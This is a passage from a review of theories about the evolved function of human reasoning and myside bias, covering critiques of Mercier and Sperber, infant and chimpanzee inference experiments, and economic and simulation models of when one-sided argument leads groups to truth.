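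Mercier and Sperber's view predicts much the same behaviour in experiments as Wald and Smith's, so Wald and Smith try to decide between the two by considering how early humans lived. In their example, Jim has found more food than he can gather alone and wants help from Sally, who doesn't know whether to trust him. On Mercier and Sperber's view, Jim needs an argument because Sally won't take his word. Wald and Smith reply that early humans probably lived in groups of a few hundred people at most, so Sally would usually have known Jim well and could have refused to work with him again if he lied. Few lies would have been worth the risk of being cast out, and those too small to punish would not have mattered much. But groups must often have had to decide where to look for food or when to move on, and modern hunter-gatherers tend to make such decisions together. Wald and Smith conclude that reasoning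 had far more chances to improve joint decisions than to overcome distrust.

This argument seems to miscount the occasions for persuasion and joint inquiry. Sally may be certain that Jim is honest and still think he has misjudged how much fruit is on the trees. When people disagree about whether to move camp, they try to persuade one another, so the same discussion is an occasion for both persuasion and joint inquiry. The frequency of such discussions therefore doesn't show whether selection favoured persuasion or joint inquiry.

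A more useful test is whether people are one-sided only about what they believe. Wald and Smith's account requires the bias to give the group a good case for each opinion someone holds. If reasoning is for persuasion, people should be just as one-sided about any position they have to defend. In another of the 2011 commentaries, Christopher Wolfe describes an experiment in which he and Anne Britt had people write essays for or against an unpopular proposal, with texts from both sides available. The writers showed myside bias just as often when they disagreed with the side they were defending as when they agreed with it, which fits the persuasion account better. But Wolfe also reports that readers found arguments more convincing when the writer mentioned the other side's points and rebutted them. One-sided arguments are therefore less persuasive, at least in writing, where the reader can't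 raise an objection and hear the answer.

### Thinking as a conversation with oneself

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran offer another compromise in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*. They draw on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who saw private thought as an internal version of conversation. A traveller at a swollen river may think that it looks shallow, then object that it looked shallow yesterday but was waist-deep. The thought has the form of an argument between two people, but its purpose is to decide whether to cross.

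Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran's main argument is based on the success of groups. If reasoning served to persuade, they say, discussion should make people quicker to defend what they already thought, but people in groups often change their minds and find the right answer. Mercier and Sperber answer that reasoning also evolved to serve listeners. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran concede that myside bias fits Mercier and Sperber's theory better, because someone deliberating has no good reason to look only for support. They don't claim that their own view is clearly superior.

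Mercier and Sperber treated the choice of a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach as a case where reasoning led people to the wrong choice, because disgust would spoil the chocolate. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran defend the choice, arguing that someone who faced a similar one in ancestral conditions would have done better by reasoning. That seems right if the disgust was groundless and food was scarce, but disgust at real cockroaches is often sensible.

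If reasoning serves private thought, the benefit of myside bias still needs explaining. Keith Frankish, also commenting on the 2011 article, suggests that people argue against their future selves, gathering reasons for an opinion or a plan so that they won't keep changing their minds. A walker two hours into a six-hour path might learn that another path from the start takes only five. Turning back would make the whole journey nine hours, so a habit of sticking with decisions can save time. Frankish thinks people value settled opinions as well as settled plans. But the benefit is harder to see for opinions about facts, since a traveller who refuses to reconsider the depth of a river may drown.

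Frankish thinks reasoning evolved for public argument and that people later put it to private use. Jonathan Evans, in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, agrees that this may have happened. In the 1970s, Evans and Peter Wason argued that people choose cards in Wason's puzzle by intuition and then use reasoning to justify the choice. But Evans also cites later evidence that people may decide against a card when they can't justify choosing it, so even reasoning used mostly to make excuses can prevent some mistakes. He adds that people can imagine the results of actions nobody has yet tried, which may be why leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945.

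Mercier and Sperber reply that people also use their mouths to play wind instruments, and that a new use becomes a biological function only if it contributes enough to fitness. This is a fair point about function, but it doesn't settle how well people reason in private. If private thought is a learned form of dialogue, people should think better alone after practising with others. Many of the Swiss students whose groups had solved the puzzle about Linda could then solve new puzzles alone. This result fits the prediction, but it is also consistent with other accounts in which people can learn from a good argument.

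### Argument as a way to act together

The philosopher Andy Norman proposed in 2016 that reasoning evolved to align people's intentions. Stimmel (2016), in *Picking Sides*, reports Norman's view that reasoning probably evolved to align each person's thinking with the facts and with other people's thinking. People who hunt together need to agree on a plan, and it helps if the plan suits the facts.

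Agreement and accuracy can have very different values. Suppose two hunters can catch a deer worth 10 units only if they go to the same valley. There is a 60 per cent chance that the deer is in the northern valley and a 40 per cent chance that it is in the southern one. Together they gain an average of 6 units in the north or 4 in the south, but they gain nothing if they split up. Agreeing on the worse valley is therefore worth 4 units more than splitting up, while choosing the better valley adds only 2. If the chances were 51 and 49 per cent, it would add only 0.2. Selection for alignment would still favour accuracy, but it would often favour agreement more.

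Norman objected to Mercier and Sperber that if reasoning served only speakers, listeners would soon learn to ignore it. Wald and Smith defend Mercier and Sperber by replying that the typical persuader in their theory hopes to cooperate with the listener, who also stands to gain. On that reading, the theory is fairly close to Norman's view, though he gives more importance to agreement for its own sake.

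Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *Argumentation, Cooperation, and Disagreement*, denies that the main function of argument is to improve knowledge. On this view, argument lets people coordinate their actions, and it flourishes where they need to cooperate but are free to disagree. Bernache Maldonado cites a proposal by Herbert Gintis and colleagues that lethal weapons helped create these conditions. Once anyone could kill anyone else, the strongest could no longer rule by strength alone, and persuasion became more valuable.

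Bernache Maldonado's main example is a family that cleans the house every Sunday morning. One daughter wants to spend the next Sunday with her friends. If her parents allow no dissent, she can only obey or defy them. If they allow it, she can explain why the outing matters and offer to do her share later. The family may then agree on an arrangement without anyone learning much about the world. Bernache Maldonado grants that plans fail when people have the facts wrong, but regards truth as mostly a means to coordination.

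Critics of such views doubt that argument brings people together. Jean Goodwin writes that its most noticeable effect is to make the participants angry, and suggests that the powerful may promote it because they usually win. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that people's interests conflict too often for argument to be a good way of reaching consensus. Bernache Maldonado replies that people cooperate far more than they fight. But much cooperation needs no argument. In Bernache Maldonado's own example, drivers coordinate by following the rules of the road.

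Bernache Maldonado accepts that the article lacks the historical evidence needed to show what has kept argument going. The claim is about why people continue to argue, so it could be true even if reasoning evolved for another purpose. If it is true, groups should reach sound conclusions when a mistake would soon spoil their plans. People who agree on where to dig for water will find out whether they were right, but those who blame a drought on a neighbour's curse can stay united in their mistake for years.

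### Deduction as a cultural invention

Deductive reasoning may have no evolved function of its own. In a deductive inference, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. An example from Dutilh Novaes's *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020) is that if all dogs are animals and Fido is a dog, then Fido is an animal. Everyday decisions rarely need such a guarantee, since a forager who is 90 per cent sure of finding fruit will usually set out. Dutilh Novaes argues that deduction developed from a special kind of dialogue.

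*A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015) describes deduction as a "semi-adversarial" exchange between two imaginary characters, Prover and Skeptic. Prover tries to establish a conclusion from premises that Skeptic has granted, and Skeptic looks for a case where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. Suppose Prover argues that leopards scratch bark and this bark is scratched, so a leopard has been here. Skeptic replies that a bear could have made the scratches. Prover then claims that only leopards leave scratches this deep. If Skeptic grants this, the bear is ruled out and the conclusion follows.

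Having a skeptic look for exceptions to each proof would make deduction conditionally reliable, though the premises could still be false. *A Dialogical Account of Proofs in Mathematical Practice*, a chapter of the book, extends this account from imaginary dialogues to real mathematicians, who take the parts of Prover and Skeptic when they write proofs and check one another's.

Cecilia Heyes argues more generally that people learn many distinctively human ways of thinking from their culture, much as they learn to read. People did not evolve to read, but trained readers are very reliable. If skill in argument is like this, natural selection explains less of it, and we can infer less about where to trust reasoning from what it evolved for. Wallace's problem also becomes smaller, because foragers needed brains that could learn mathematics but did not need to use mathematics.

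Some evidence suggests that training affects how people reason. Frankish points out that people's reasoning strategies differ greatly and respond to instruction. He thinks people mostly pick up rules about words, such as what may follow from an "if" sentence, by arguing with others. Wolfe reports that only about 15 per cent of American students in their last year of school write arguments adequately, and that 37 per cent of participants in one set of studies failed to reject unsupported arguments. Tutorials reduced myside bias. This counts against the view that the bias is a fixed part of an evolved ability, though training can also restrain tendencies that did evolve, as when roofers get used to heights.

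Learned standards can be good or bad, so no general conclusion about reliability follows from this account. People also need some ability to draw inferences before they can learn any standards.

### Inference before language

Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020), in *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, tested whether 14-month-olds can reason by elimination. The infants watched films in which a hand repeatedly chose one of two toys, for example a car rather than a ball. The toys had identical tops, so when the films then hid their lower parts, the infants could not tell which was which. The ball then briefly came out and went back, so the other toy had to be the car.

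When the hand then took the ball, the infants looked for an average of 10 seconds, and when it took the hidden car, 6.9 seconds. Researchers treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants had apparently worked out where the car was and expected the hand to choose it. To check whether the ball had merely attracted attention by moving, the researchers showed other infants the same test after films in which the hand had taken the car with no other toy present. These infants looked longer when the hand took the hidden car (15.4 seconds, against 6.6 for the ball), so the ball's movement alone could not explain the first result.

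Each experiment had only 24 infants, and looking times are indirect evidence. But slightly older children show the same ability through their actions. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 toddlers aged about two to three used elimination to learn words and facts about a person, and to find the winner of a race.

This ability has limits. In another task, one reward is in cup A or B and another is in C or D. If A turns out to be empty, B must hold a reward, while C and D each have an even chance. Children under three did not reliably choose B. They may not have understood the alternatives, or they may have struggled to keep four cups in mind.

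These results suggest that at least one simple kind of deduction comes before any practice in debate, and that debate between Prover and Skeptic may have refined an ability people already had. The results are consistent with Mercier and Sperber's 2011 statement that there was no evidence of reasoning in animals or in children too young to speak. They meant reasoning in the narrow sense, and an infant could conclude that the toy is a car without representing why.

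### Chimpanzees and evidence

Chimpanzees can also use elimination. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees chose between two cups and could then exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They accepted the exchange more often when they had not seen where the food went, apparently because they were less sure of a guess. When they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen, they adjusted their choice.

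In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees weigh reasons. They gave the animals evidence that food was in one place and then evidence that it was in another. The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and changed it when the new evidence was stronger. The researchers conclude that the chimpanzees represented the evidence explicitly and compared it.

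*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a subtler test with 22 chimpanzees. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch after seeing the stone. The same happened when the experimenter revealed that what had looked like food through blurry glass was a picture of an apple stuck to a screen. The stone and the picture removed a reason to think the food was where the chimpanzee had first chosen, without being evidence that it was elsewhere.

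Hanna Schleihauf, quoted by ScienceAlert, sees changing one's mind in this way as evidence of being "really aware why you hold certain beliefs". But an animal could also do this by keeping track of probabilities, without any idea of a reason. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, food always rattles, and each box has a 10 per cent chance of also containing a stone that rattles. A rattle in the first box raises the chance that the food is there from 50 to about 91 per cent. Finding a stone in that box brings the chance back to 50 per cent, because the stone would have rattled anyway, so the animal would lose its preference for the first box.

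Even on the modest explanation, these experiments count against Sperber's suggestion that coherence checking evolved as a defence against lies and is probably unique to humans. The chimpanzees compared conflicting evidence about food although nobody was trying to persuade them. Perhaps the common ancestors of chimpanzees and humans could already do this. If so, the first people to argue could judge evidence with an ability that had evolved for finding food. That would help to explain why listeners' standards depend on truth, at least for claims about nearby objects.

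Judging another's evidence may be harder. In another experiment in the 2026 abstract, a competitor chose the opposite location, and the chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had looked at the evidence first. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves had it. The result was barely significant (p = 0.043), and the competitor was not trying to communicate with them.

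*Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two-year-olds, dogs and pigs could learn whom to trust. They watched two people indicate where a reward was. One person was always right, and the other was right half the time, no better than guessing between two places. When both people later used a new gesture, none of the groups followed the reliable person more than the other. Detecting an unreliable speaker is a basic part of epistemic vigilance, but this ability may develop later in childhood or need more help from language. The task may also have confused the children, who had to remember two people and connect different gestures.

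Norman's claim about human uniqueness is narrower than Mercier and Sperber's, and these experiments don't contradict it. He allows that other animals draw inferences but holds that only people offer reasons to one another and respond to them. A chimpanzee that sees the stone may change its own mind, but none of these experiments involved one chimpanzee showing the stone to another to change its mind. The ability to weigh evidence therefore seems older than argument, while the habit of exchanging reasons may be uniquely human.

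### What the accounts predict

All these accounts allow groups to do well, so another experiment showing that discussion helps would not decide between them. An experiment that varied what people gain by arguing would be more informative. For example, if Dessalles is right, people should look harder for errors when others will know who found them, even if the answer makes no difference to anyone. If Wald and Smith are right, people should look harder when they will all have to act on the answer, even if nobody gets the credit. Some predictions in the table follow from the accounts but are not stated in them.

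| Account | People alone | People in groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Mercier and Sperber**: producing and evaluating arguments | One-sided, and easily satisfied with their own reasons | More accurate when members disagree and want the right answer |
| **Dessalles**: showing skill at catching lies and errors | Little effort to find their own errors, unless they expect a challenge | Quick to expose contradictions, especially those an audience will notice |
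| **Wald and Smith**: improving individual beliefs through joint reasoning | Overconfident and one-sided about what they believe | Often better than any member alone, if opinions differ |
| **Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran**: private deliberation in the form of dialogue | Able to correct themselves, and better at it after practice with others | Willing to change their minds, with benefits for later private thought |
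| **Norman**: aligning people with the world and with one another | Inclined to prepare reasons that will win others over | Likely to reach a shared view, which is more accurate when mistakes spoil joint plans |
| **Bernache Maldonado**: coordinating joint action | No clear prediction | Most likely to settle disagreements when members need one another and can safely dissent |
| **Dutilh Novaes and Heyes**: culturally learned skills | Good or bad depending on training | Best where people have learned to look for counterexamples |

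## Does one-sided argument lead to truth? An objection and the models, to 2026

Most of these accounts predict that people in a group will argue for their own side, and several treat this as useful to the group. Dogramaci doubts that it is useful even to the speaker. If he is right, the argumentative theory fails to explain myside bias, the finding that Mercier and Sperber rely on most. Even if he is wrong, one-sided argument could benefit speakers without leading anyone to the truth. Economists and philosophers have built models that help show when one-sided argument does lead to the truth.

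### What a speaker gains

A speaker would clearly benefit from making others believe whatever suited him, but myside bias only helps him spread what he already believes.

Suppose a forager finds a tree full of fruit and wants the others to think it is bare so that he can keep the fruit for himself. Myside bias instead leads him to find reasons for thinking the tree is full. If he convinces the others of this, they may help him carry the fruit home, or they may eat most of it. Dogramaci points out that it is easy to imagine cases where convincing others helps and cases where it hurts, and that Mercier and Sperber have not shown which is typical.

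He then considers who has the better evidence, using the example of two people who disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow.

If a speaker and a listener disagree despite having the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it, and it is as likely to be the speaker as the listener. A speaker who pushes his own view will therefore spread mistakes about as often as he corrects them.

If the speaker knows he has extra evidence, he can share it. Someone who has heard the forecast only has to repeat it, and then both people have the same evidence, as in the first case.

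If the speaker has better evidence but doesn't realise it, pushing his view would do some good. But a speaker who can't tell whether his evidence is better will push just as hard when it is worse. Dogramaci allows that arguing may have the small benefit of showing two people which of them knows more.

The second case is slightly oversimplified. A listener who distrusts the speaker may not believe his report of the forecast, and may need an explanation of why it matters. This gives the speaker a reason to argue, but not a reason to look only for support for his view.

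Mercier read a draft of the article and replied that people do best to start by assuming their own beliefs are true, then let listeners sort the true ones from the false. Dogramaci was not convinced. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who meets an equally well-informed opponent should move toward the opponent's view or stand firm, and he saw no reason to think that standing firm helps two people find the truth faster. He said it would take a surprising argument to show that it does.

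Two findings from earlier experiments weaken his objection. Wolfe and Britt's writers were just as one-sided when they had to defend a view they disagreed with, so the bias seems to follow the side a person is defending more than the person's beliefs. People who expect to argue for a side also come to believe in it, as the debaters did. If beliefs tend to shift toward whatever a speaker has reason to argue for, then a speaker who finds reasons for his beliefs is often also finding reasons for positions that benefit him. This makes myside bias easier to explain, but it is bad for listeners, who then learn more about a speaker's interests and less about the world from his sincere opinion.

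### Two engineers and a bridge

Mercier and Sperber could also answer that the benefit comes from the whole conversation, not from any one attempt to persuade. In *The Enigma of Reason*, they imagine two engineers, Ella and Dick, who will build a bridge together and both want a good one. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever bridge. Each could study the advantages and drawbacks of both designs. Or each could collect only the points for their own design and against the other's, and they could then judge each other's arguments. If judging an argument is easier than finding one, the second way gets them the same result with about half the work.

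Dogramaci accepts that this avoids duplication but doubts that it explains why the bias evolved. Designing a bridge involves unusually many considerations, but in most everyday choices the reasons on each side are not hard to find, and when people miss them, it is usually because of myside bias. He also grants that lawyers probably do better when they represent only one side, but says that nobody knows why. If human minds just happen to work that way, that fact can't explain the bias, because it needs explaining itself.

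He finds a better case in mathematics. Someone who spends years trying to prove a conjecture may prove smaller results along the way that nobody would have found by dividing their attention. But few ordinary arguments are as long as a mathematical proof.

To see what the division of labour depends on, suppose that 20 considerations bear on the choice between two bridge designs, ten favouring each, and that each engineer has time to find ten.

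| How the engineers search | Considerations they find between them |
|---|---|
| Both search without bias | 15 on average, because they find some of the same ones |
| Each searches for their own side, and they disagree | 20 |
| Each searches for their own side, and they agree | 10, all favouring the same design |

If the engineers are as likely to agree as to disagree, biased engineers find 15 considerations on average, the same as unbiased ones. If they agree four times out of five, the biased engineers find only 12. Bias therefore helps only when the people arguing disagree more often than not. That may be common, since people who agree seldom bother to argue. But two unbiased engineers would find all 20 every time if they tossed a coin to decide who would research which design, although this takes planning and bias does not.

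A listener could also benefit from looking for reasons against what the speaker says. Dogramaci credits this point to David Henderson. Myside bias would help Dick do this when he disagreed with Ella, since reasons against her design support his own, but it would hinder him when he agreed with her.

### Excuses and solitary thought

Dogramaci has a different objection to the second function that Mercier and Sperber proposed, justifying oneself. He cannot tell how it is supposed to benefit anyone. He thinks that saying people give reasons to manage their reputations is like saying they sleep in order to rest, because it names an effect without explaining how that effect helped anyone survive or reproduce. The difficulty is greater because Mercier and Sperber hold that the reasons people give are mostly not what moved them, so it is unclear why others should use made-up motives to decide whom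 to trust.

One possible answer is that a false reason for a past action can still help others predict what the person will do next. The man who left the hunt early said he had seen rain coming. Perhaps he was only tired. Either way, he can't easily blame a companion who leaves when it looks like rain, and people will ask questions if he stays out in a storm the following week. Mercier and Sperber mention commitments and mutual expectations only briefly. If this is how justification works, it makes people more predictable without making them better at knowing their own motives.

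Finally, Dogramaci asks why reasoning would have evolved to work badly in private. Human eyes detect only a narrow band of light, partly because eyes first evolved in water, where other wavelengths travel poorly. Mercier and Sperber would have to show that early humans had little occasion to reason alone to give a similar explanation for reasoning. Dogramaci thinks a bit of unbiased solitary reasoning would often have helped a hunter-gatherer.

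That seems right, but the hunter-gatherer may not have needed reasoning in the narrow sense. Chimpanzees can weigh evidence about food without, as far as anyone knows, giving reasons to one another. If early humans could do the same, unbiased inference would have met many of their private needs, so selection for a second, unbiased way of reasoning would have been weaker. Such inference would not have helped with problems that require a long chain of explicit steps.

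### Proof that nobody can forge

Mercier and Sperber expect argument to favour the truth because listeners reject bad reasons. Economists have worked out a simple case in which listeners can learn the whole truth from a speaker who wants only to profit from them.

A seller has a product whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and has a certificate that proves it. He can show the certificate or keep quiet, but he can't forge one. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

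If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average quality and pay 3. Sellers with articles of quality 4 or 5 would then earn more by showing their certificates. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller has an article of quality 3 or less, and the process continues.

| Quality of articles whose sellers are silent | What buyers pay a silent seller | Who gains by showing proof |
|---|---|---|
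| 1 to 5 | 3 | Sellers with 4 or 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | Sellers with 3 |
| 1 or 2 | 1.5 | Sellers with 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end, every seller except the one with the worst article shows proof of quality, and buyers can infer the quality of the worst article from its seller's silence. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) contains an early analysis of this kind. No seller cares whether buyers know the truth, but buyers' suspicion makes hiding it unprofitable.

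This depends on enough buyers being suspicious. Suppose half of them infer nothing from silence and offer 3 to any seller who stays silent, and sellers can't tell which kind a buyer is. Sellers with articles of quality 1 or 2 then stay silent. They are offered 1.5 by suspicious buyers and 3 by trusting ones, and the average of 2.25 is more than they would get by showing proof. The trusting buyers pay twice what these articles are worth on average.

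Buyers also have to know that the seller has a certificate. Suppose half the sellers at each level of quality have none. A silent seller may be hiding a poor article or may be unable to prove that he has a good one. Sellers who can prove a quality of 3 or more do so, while those who could prove only 1 or 2 stay silent, as do the sellers without certificates. Buyers can't tell these two groups apart, so they offer every silent seller about 2.57, which is too much for some articles and much too little for others.

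This second problem is serious for arguments. When a speaker mentions no drawbacks to his plan, listeners can't tell whether he is hiding them or never looked for any. People with a myside bias often don't look. Listeners therefore have less reason to suspect the speaker of dishonesty, but they also learn less from his silence than the buyers learn from the seller's.

Without certificates, talk would be useless in this market. Every seller wants the highest possible price and could claim a quality of 5, so buyers would ignore the claim and pay 3. By contrast, two hunters who want to meet can tell each other which valley they are going to and be believed without proof, because neither gains by lying.

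Most arguments fall somewhere between a certificate and a bare claim. A listener who is told that leopards scratch bark and that this bark is scratched can work out unaided that a leopard didn't necessarily scratch it, but may have to walk to the tree to check that the bark is scratched at all. On this model, arguing with someone whose interests differ from one's own should be most informative about logic and facts that are close at hand, and least informative about distant events and private motives.

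### Rivals who want opposite things

A second speaker can keep a trusting buyer from being misled. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines what a decision-maker can learn from people who care only about which decision is made. If two such people have opposite interests and know all the facts, they can reveal everything relevant by competing, even though each hides whatever hurts their own case.

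The buyer who always offers 3 when nobody proves anything will reach the right value every time, without being suspicious of anyone, if a rival who wants a low price can also prove the quality. If the article is worth 4 or 5, the seller proves it. If it is worth 1 or 2, the rival does. If it is worth 3, neither has any reason to speak, and the buyer's guess is correct.

This defence of one-sided argument is better than any that relies on the arguers' honesty or skill, but it needs two well-informed sides whose interests conflict on the point at issue. Two rival lamp sellers would each gladly prove that the other's lamp is dim, but neither would mention that all such lamps catch fire. Similarly, when people on both sides of an argument share a false belief, neither side has a motive to expose it.

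The rivals in this example already have their evidence, but in real disputes somebody has to make the effort to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why two advocates with a stake in the outcome can do this better than a neutral investigator.

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies their argument. A chief must decide whether to move the camp north, move it south or stay. Looking for evidence for either move takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the camp stays. The chief can't see how hard anyone has looked, so any reward has to depend on the decision.

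Suppose the chief sends one neutral scout and rewards the scout whenever the camp moves. (A reward for staying would also go to a scout who didn't search and reported nothing.) Searching in one direction gives the scout a 40 per cent chance of earning the reward. Searching in both raises the chance only to 48 per cent, because the camp then moves only if exactly one of the two searches succeeds. The reward must therefore be at least 12.5 units to make the second search worthwhile. At that minimum, the scout receives 6 units on average for 2 units of work.

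Suppose instead that the chief sends two advocates and rewards each only if the camp moves in that advocate's direction. Each earns the reward when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A reward of about 4.2 units is enough to make each of them search, and the chief pays only 2 units on average. The neutral scout is expensive because finding evidence for one side cancels the value of evidence already found for the other. The scout would also be tempted to hide the second discovery, whereas an advocate would be eager to announce it.

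Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) note in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit in advance to payments that depend on the outcome. A court or a government can do this more easily than a group of friends. But people who argue about where to camp usually gain something if their side wins, even if only the pleasure of being right, so they may look for evidence without payment.

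The model supports advocacy, but advocates don't need a myside bias. The chief needs someone on each side with a reason to look, and a scout can argue for the north while knowing that the south is better. That scout will make better decisions on every other occasion than one who believes their own argument.

### How stubbornness can help a group

In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor describe a model that comes closer to the surprising argument Dogramaci asked for. They simulate people who judge evidence by how well it fits their existing opinions, and ask whether this makes the group more or less likely to find the right answer. The chapter presents part of a larger study they published in 2024.

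The members of a group play two slot machines. Machine A pays out 49.9 per cent of the time and machine B 50 per cent, but nobody in the group knows this. In each round, every member plays whichever machine they think is better 1,000 times and reports the results to the others. A member who knows of α wins and β losses on a machine estimates its chance of paying out as

α/(α + β).

Everyone starts with between 0 and 4 imaginary wins and losses on each machine, so early results can easily change their minds. Someone who starts with two wins and two losses and then sees three losses lowers their estimate of the chance of winning from 50 to about 29 per cent. After 500 wins and 500 losses, the same three losses would hardly change the estimate.

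Such a group can easily settle on the worse machine. Over 1,000 plays, luck alone typically moves the share of wins by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the real difference between the machines. If B has a bad run early on, everyone may switch to A, and with nobody playing B, the group won't learn that B is better.

To add confirmation bias, Gabriel and O’Connor let members ignore other people's results. A member works out the probability λ of getting those results if their own beliefs are right, and accepts them with probability

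*p* = λ*ᵗ*,

where *t* measures how strong the bias is. If *t* is 0, members accept everything. If λ is 0.1, a member accepts the results 56 per cent of the time when *t* is 0.25, 32 per cent when it is 0.5 and 17 per cent when it is 0.75. Members always accept their own results.

Groups with more of this bias were more likely to settle on the better machine. Members who preferred B kept playing it through a run of bad luck, so the group collected more evidence about both machines before deciding. Bias also slowed agreement. Every group without bias agreed within 10,000 rounds, but a few with *t* at 0.75 had still not agreed after 30,000. A group with little time to decide would do better with less biased members.

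A stronger bias, however, split some groups permanently into two camps. In the larger study, Gabriel and O'Connor had members reject outright any result that seemed too unlikely. People who preferred A never accepted the results that would have changed their minds, and as this bias grew stronger, fewer people on average ended up with the right answer. If members had even a small chance of accepting unwelcome evidence, they could still influence one another, and the group eventually came to agree.

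"Moderate" bias is quite extreme in this model, because any exact result of 1,000 plays is improbable. Someone who is certain that a machine pays out half the time should give exactly 500 wins a probability of only about 2.5 per cent. With *t* at 0.5, this person would accept even that result only 16 per cent of the time. Members of these groups therefore ignore most of what they hear, including results that support their beliefs. Part of the benefit may come from hearing less from one another, since groups with fewer connections also settled on the right answer more often in earlier models of the same kind. However, bias also helped in a version where members considered only which machine the results favoured.

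The model also differs from Mercier and Sperber's account, in which people are biased when they produce arguments but mostly not when they evaluate them. The model's members are biased when they evaluate evidence but completely honest when they report it. A member who prefers B reports every loss on B, whereas someone with a myside bias in producing arguments would mention only the wins. The model therefore gives good support to the idea that stubborn people can help a group, but little to the idea that one-sided argument can.

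Bias can also help in other models, under certain conditions. In Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk's *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, simulated agents watch one another choose between two options and give more weight to results that confirm what they think, which can improve what the group learns. The philosopher Uwe Peters similarly argues that in science, researchers who set out to confirm a conclusion they already favour can make the whole field more reliable even when their own thinking suffers.

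*The Wisdom of the Small Crowd* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2023) modelled discussions in which agents exchange arguments about a yes-or-no question and overrate the ones that support their own side. Whether this bias helped or hurt the group depended heavily on how strong it was on each side. This is troubling because nothing ensures that the people who are right will be the more biased ones. Small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the right answer through discussion.

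### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

People can make argument less useful without any wish to persuade or deceive. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, modelled two debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each debater's satisfaction at the end is

*u* = *wv* − *d*,

where *v* is the number of true beliefs they finish with, *d* is the number of times they changed their mind about something along the way, and *w* is how much they value a true belief. If *w* is 2.5, one more true belief is worth two changes of mind but not three.

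The debaters disagree about a few separate claims, such as whether the herd crossed the ford last night, whether the tracks there are fresh and whether the hunters should go north. These three claims have eight possible combinations of answers, one of which is correct. An argument of the form "*p*, therefore *q*" rules out every combination in which *p* is true and *q* is false, so "the herd crossed last night, therefore the tracks are fresh" rules out two of the eight. A debater who believed that the herd had crossed but that the tracks were old now has to give up one of those beliefs, and chooses the remaining combination that requires the fewest changes.

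A strategy consists of a rule for choosing premises and a rule for choosing conclusions. Each rule uses one of four kinds of claim: those the debater accepts, those the debater rejects, those the other debater accepts or those the other debater rejects. This gives 16 strategies, and a seventeenth is to refuse to debate. Handfield and colleagues sort them into four groups.

| Group | Example | Who may have to change their mind |
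|---|---|---|
| Bold | Arguing from one's own beliefs to something one rejects | The person arguing, every time |
| Compromising | Arguing from one's own beliefs to something the other person believes | The person arguing, if the two disagree about the conclusion |
| Conservative | Arguing from one's own beliefs to something else one believes | Only the other person |
| Refusenik | Arguing from something one rejects to something the other accepts, or refusing to debate | Nobody |

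In the basic model, debaters make only valid arguments, which never rule out the correct combination. The pair then does best when at least one of them is bold, because each bold argument exposes a conflict in somebody's beliefs. But bold debaters have to change their minds often, so each would rather the other be bold, just as two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each rather the other dig.

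The debaters' choices depend on how much they value truth. If they value it little, both refuse to debate and are right about half the claims, the same as guessing. If they value it very highly and expect a short debate, both are bold. In between, one is often bold while the other compromises and learns from the bold one's efforts, so the pair is somewhat less accurate than it could have been.

More surprisingly, debaters who care more about truth sometimes reach less of it. Over a narrow range of parameter values, no fixed pair of strategies is stable, so the debaters vary their strategies unpredictably, as people do in rock, paper, scissors. This mixing is stable only if each debater makes the other indifferent between the strategies the other is using. As a result, the more one debater wants the truth, the less often the other can use the strategy that would help to reveal it.

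Handfield and colleagues next allowed debaters to accept some invalid arguments. An invalid argument can permanently rule out the correct combination, after which further arguments, even valid ones, can take the debaters further from the truth. If each argument has a 5 per cent chance of ruling out the correct answer, that answer has only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 arguments. In long debates, strategies that leave debaters with no more arguments to make do better than bold ones, in which debaters carry on until only one position is left. Over much of the range that Handfield and colleagues studied, the debaters' best choice is not to debate.

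This fits the argument that whether debate leads to truth depends on how well listeners judge reasons, and adds that poor judgement gets more harmful the longer people argue. Unlike real people, the model's debaters can't reconsider an argument they once accepted, which tends to make its results worse than real life. They also don't care what the other person believes, so they have no motive to present a bad argument as a good one, which tends to make the results better.

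### Selecting for persuasion directly

Researchers can select for persuasiveness in the instructions given to language models (programs that generate text), though they can't breed people for it. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) cite Mercier and Sperber's link between persuasion and giving reasons, and test whether selecting for persuasion gives better results than selecting for truth.

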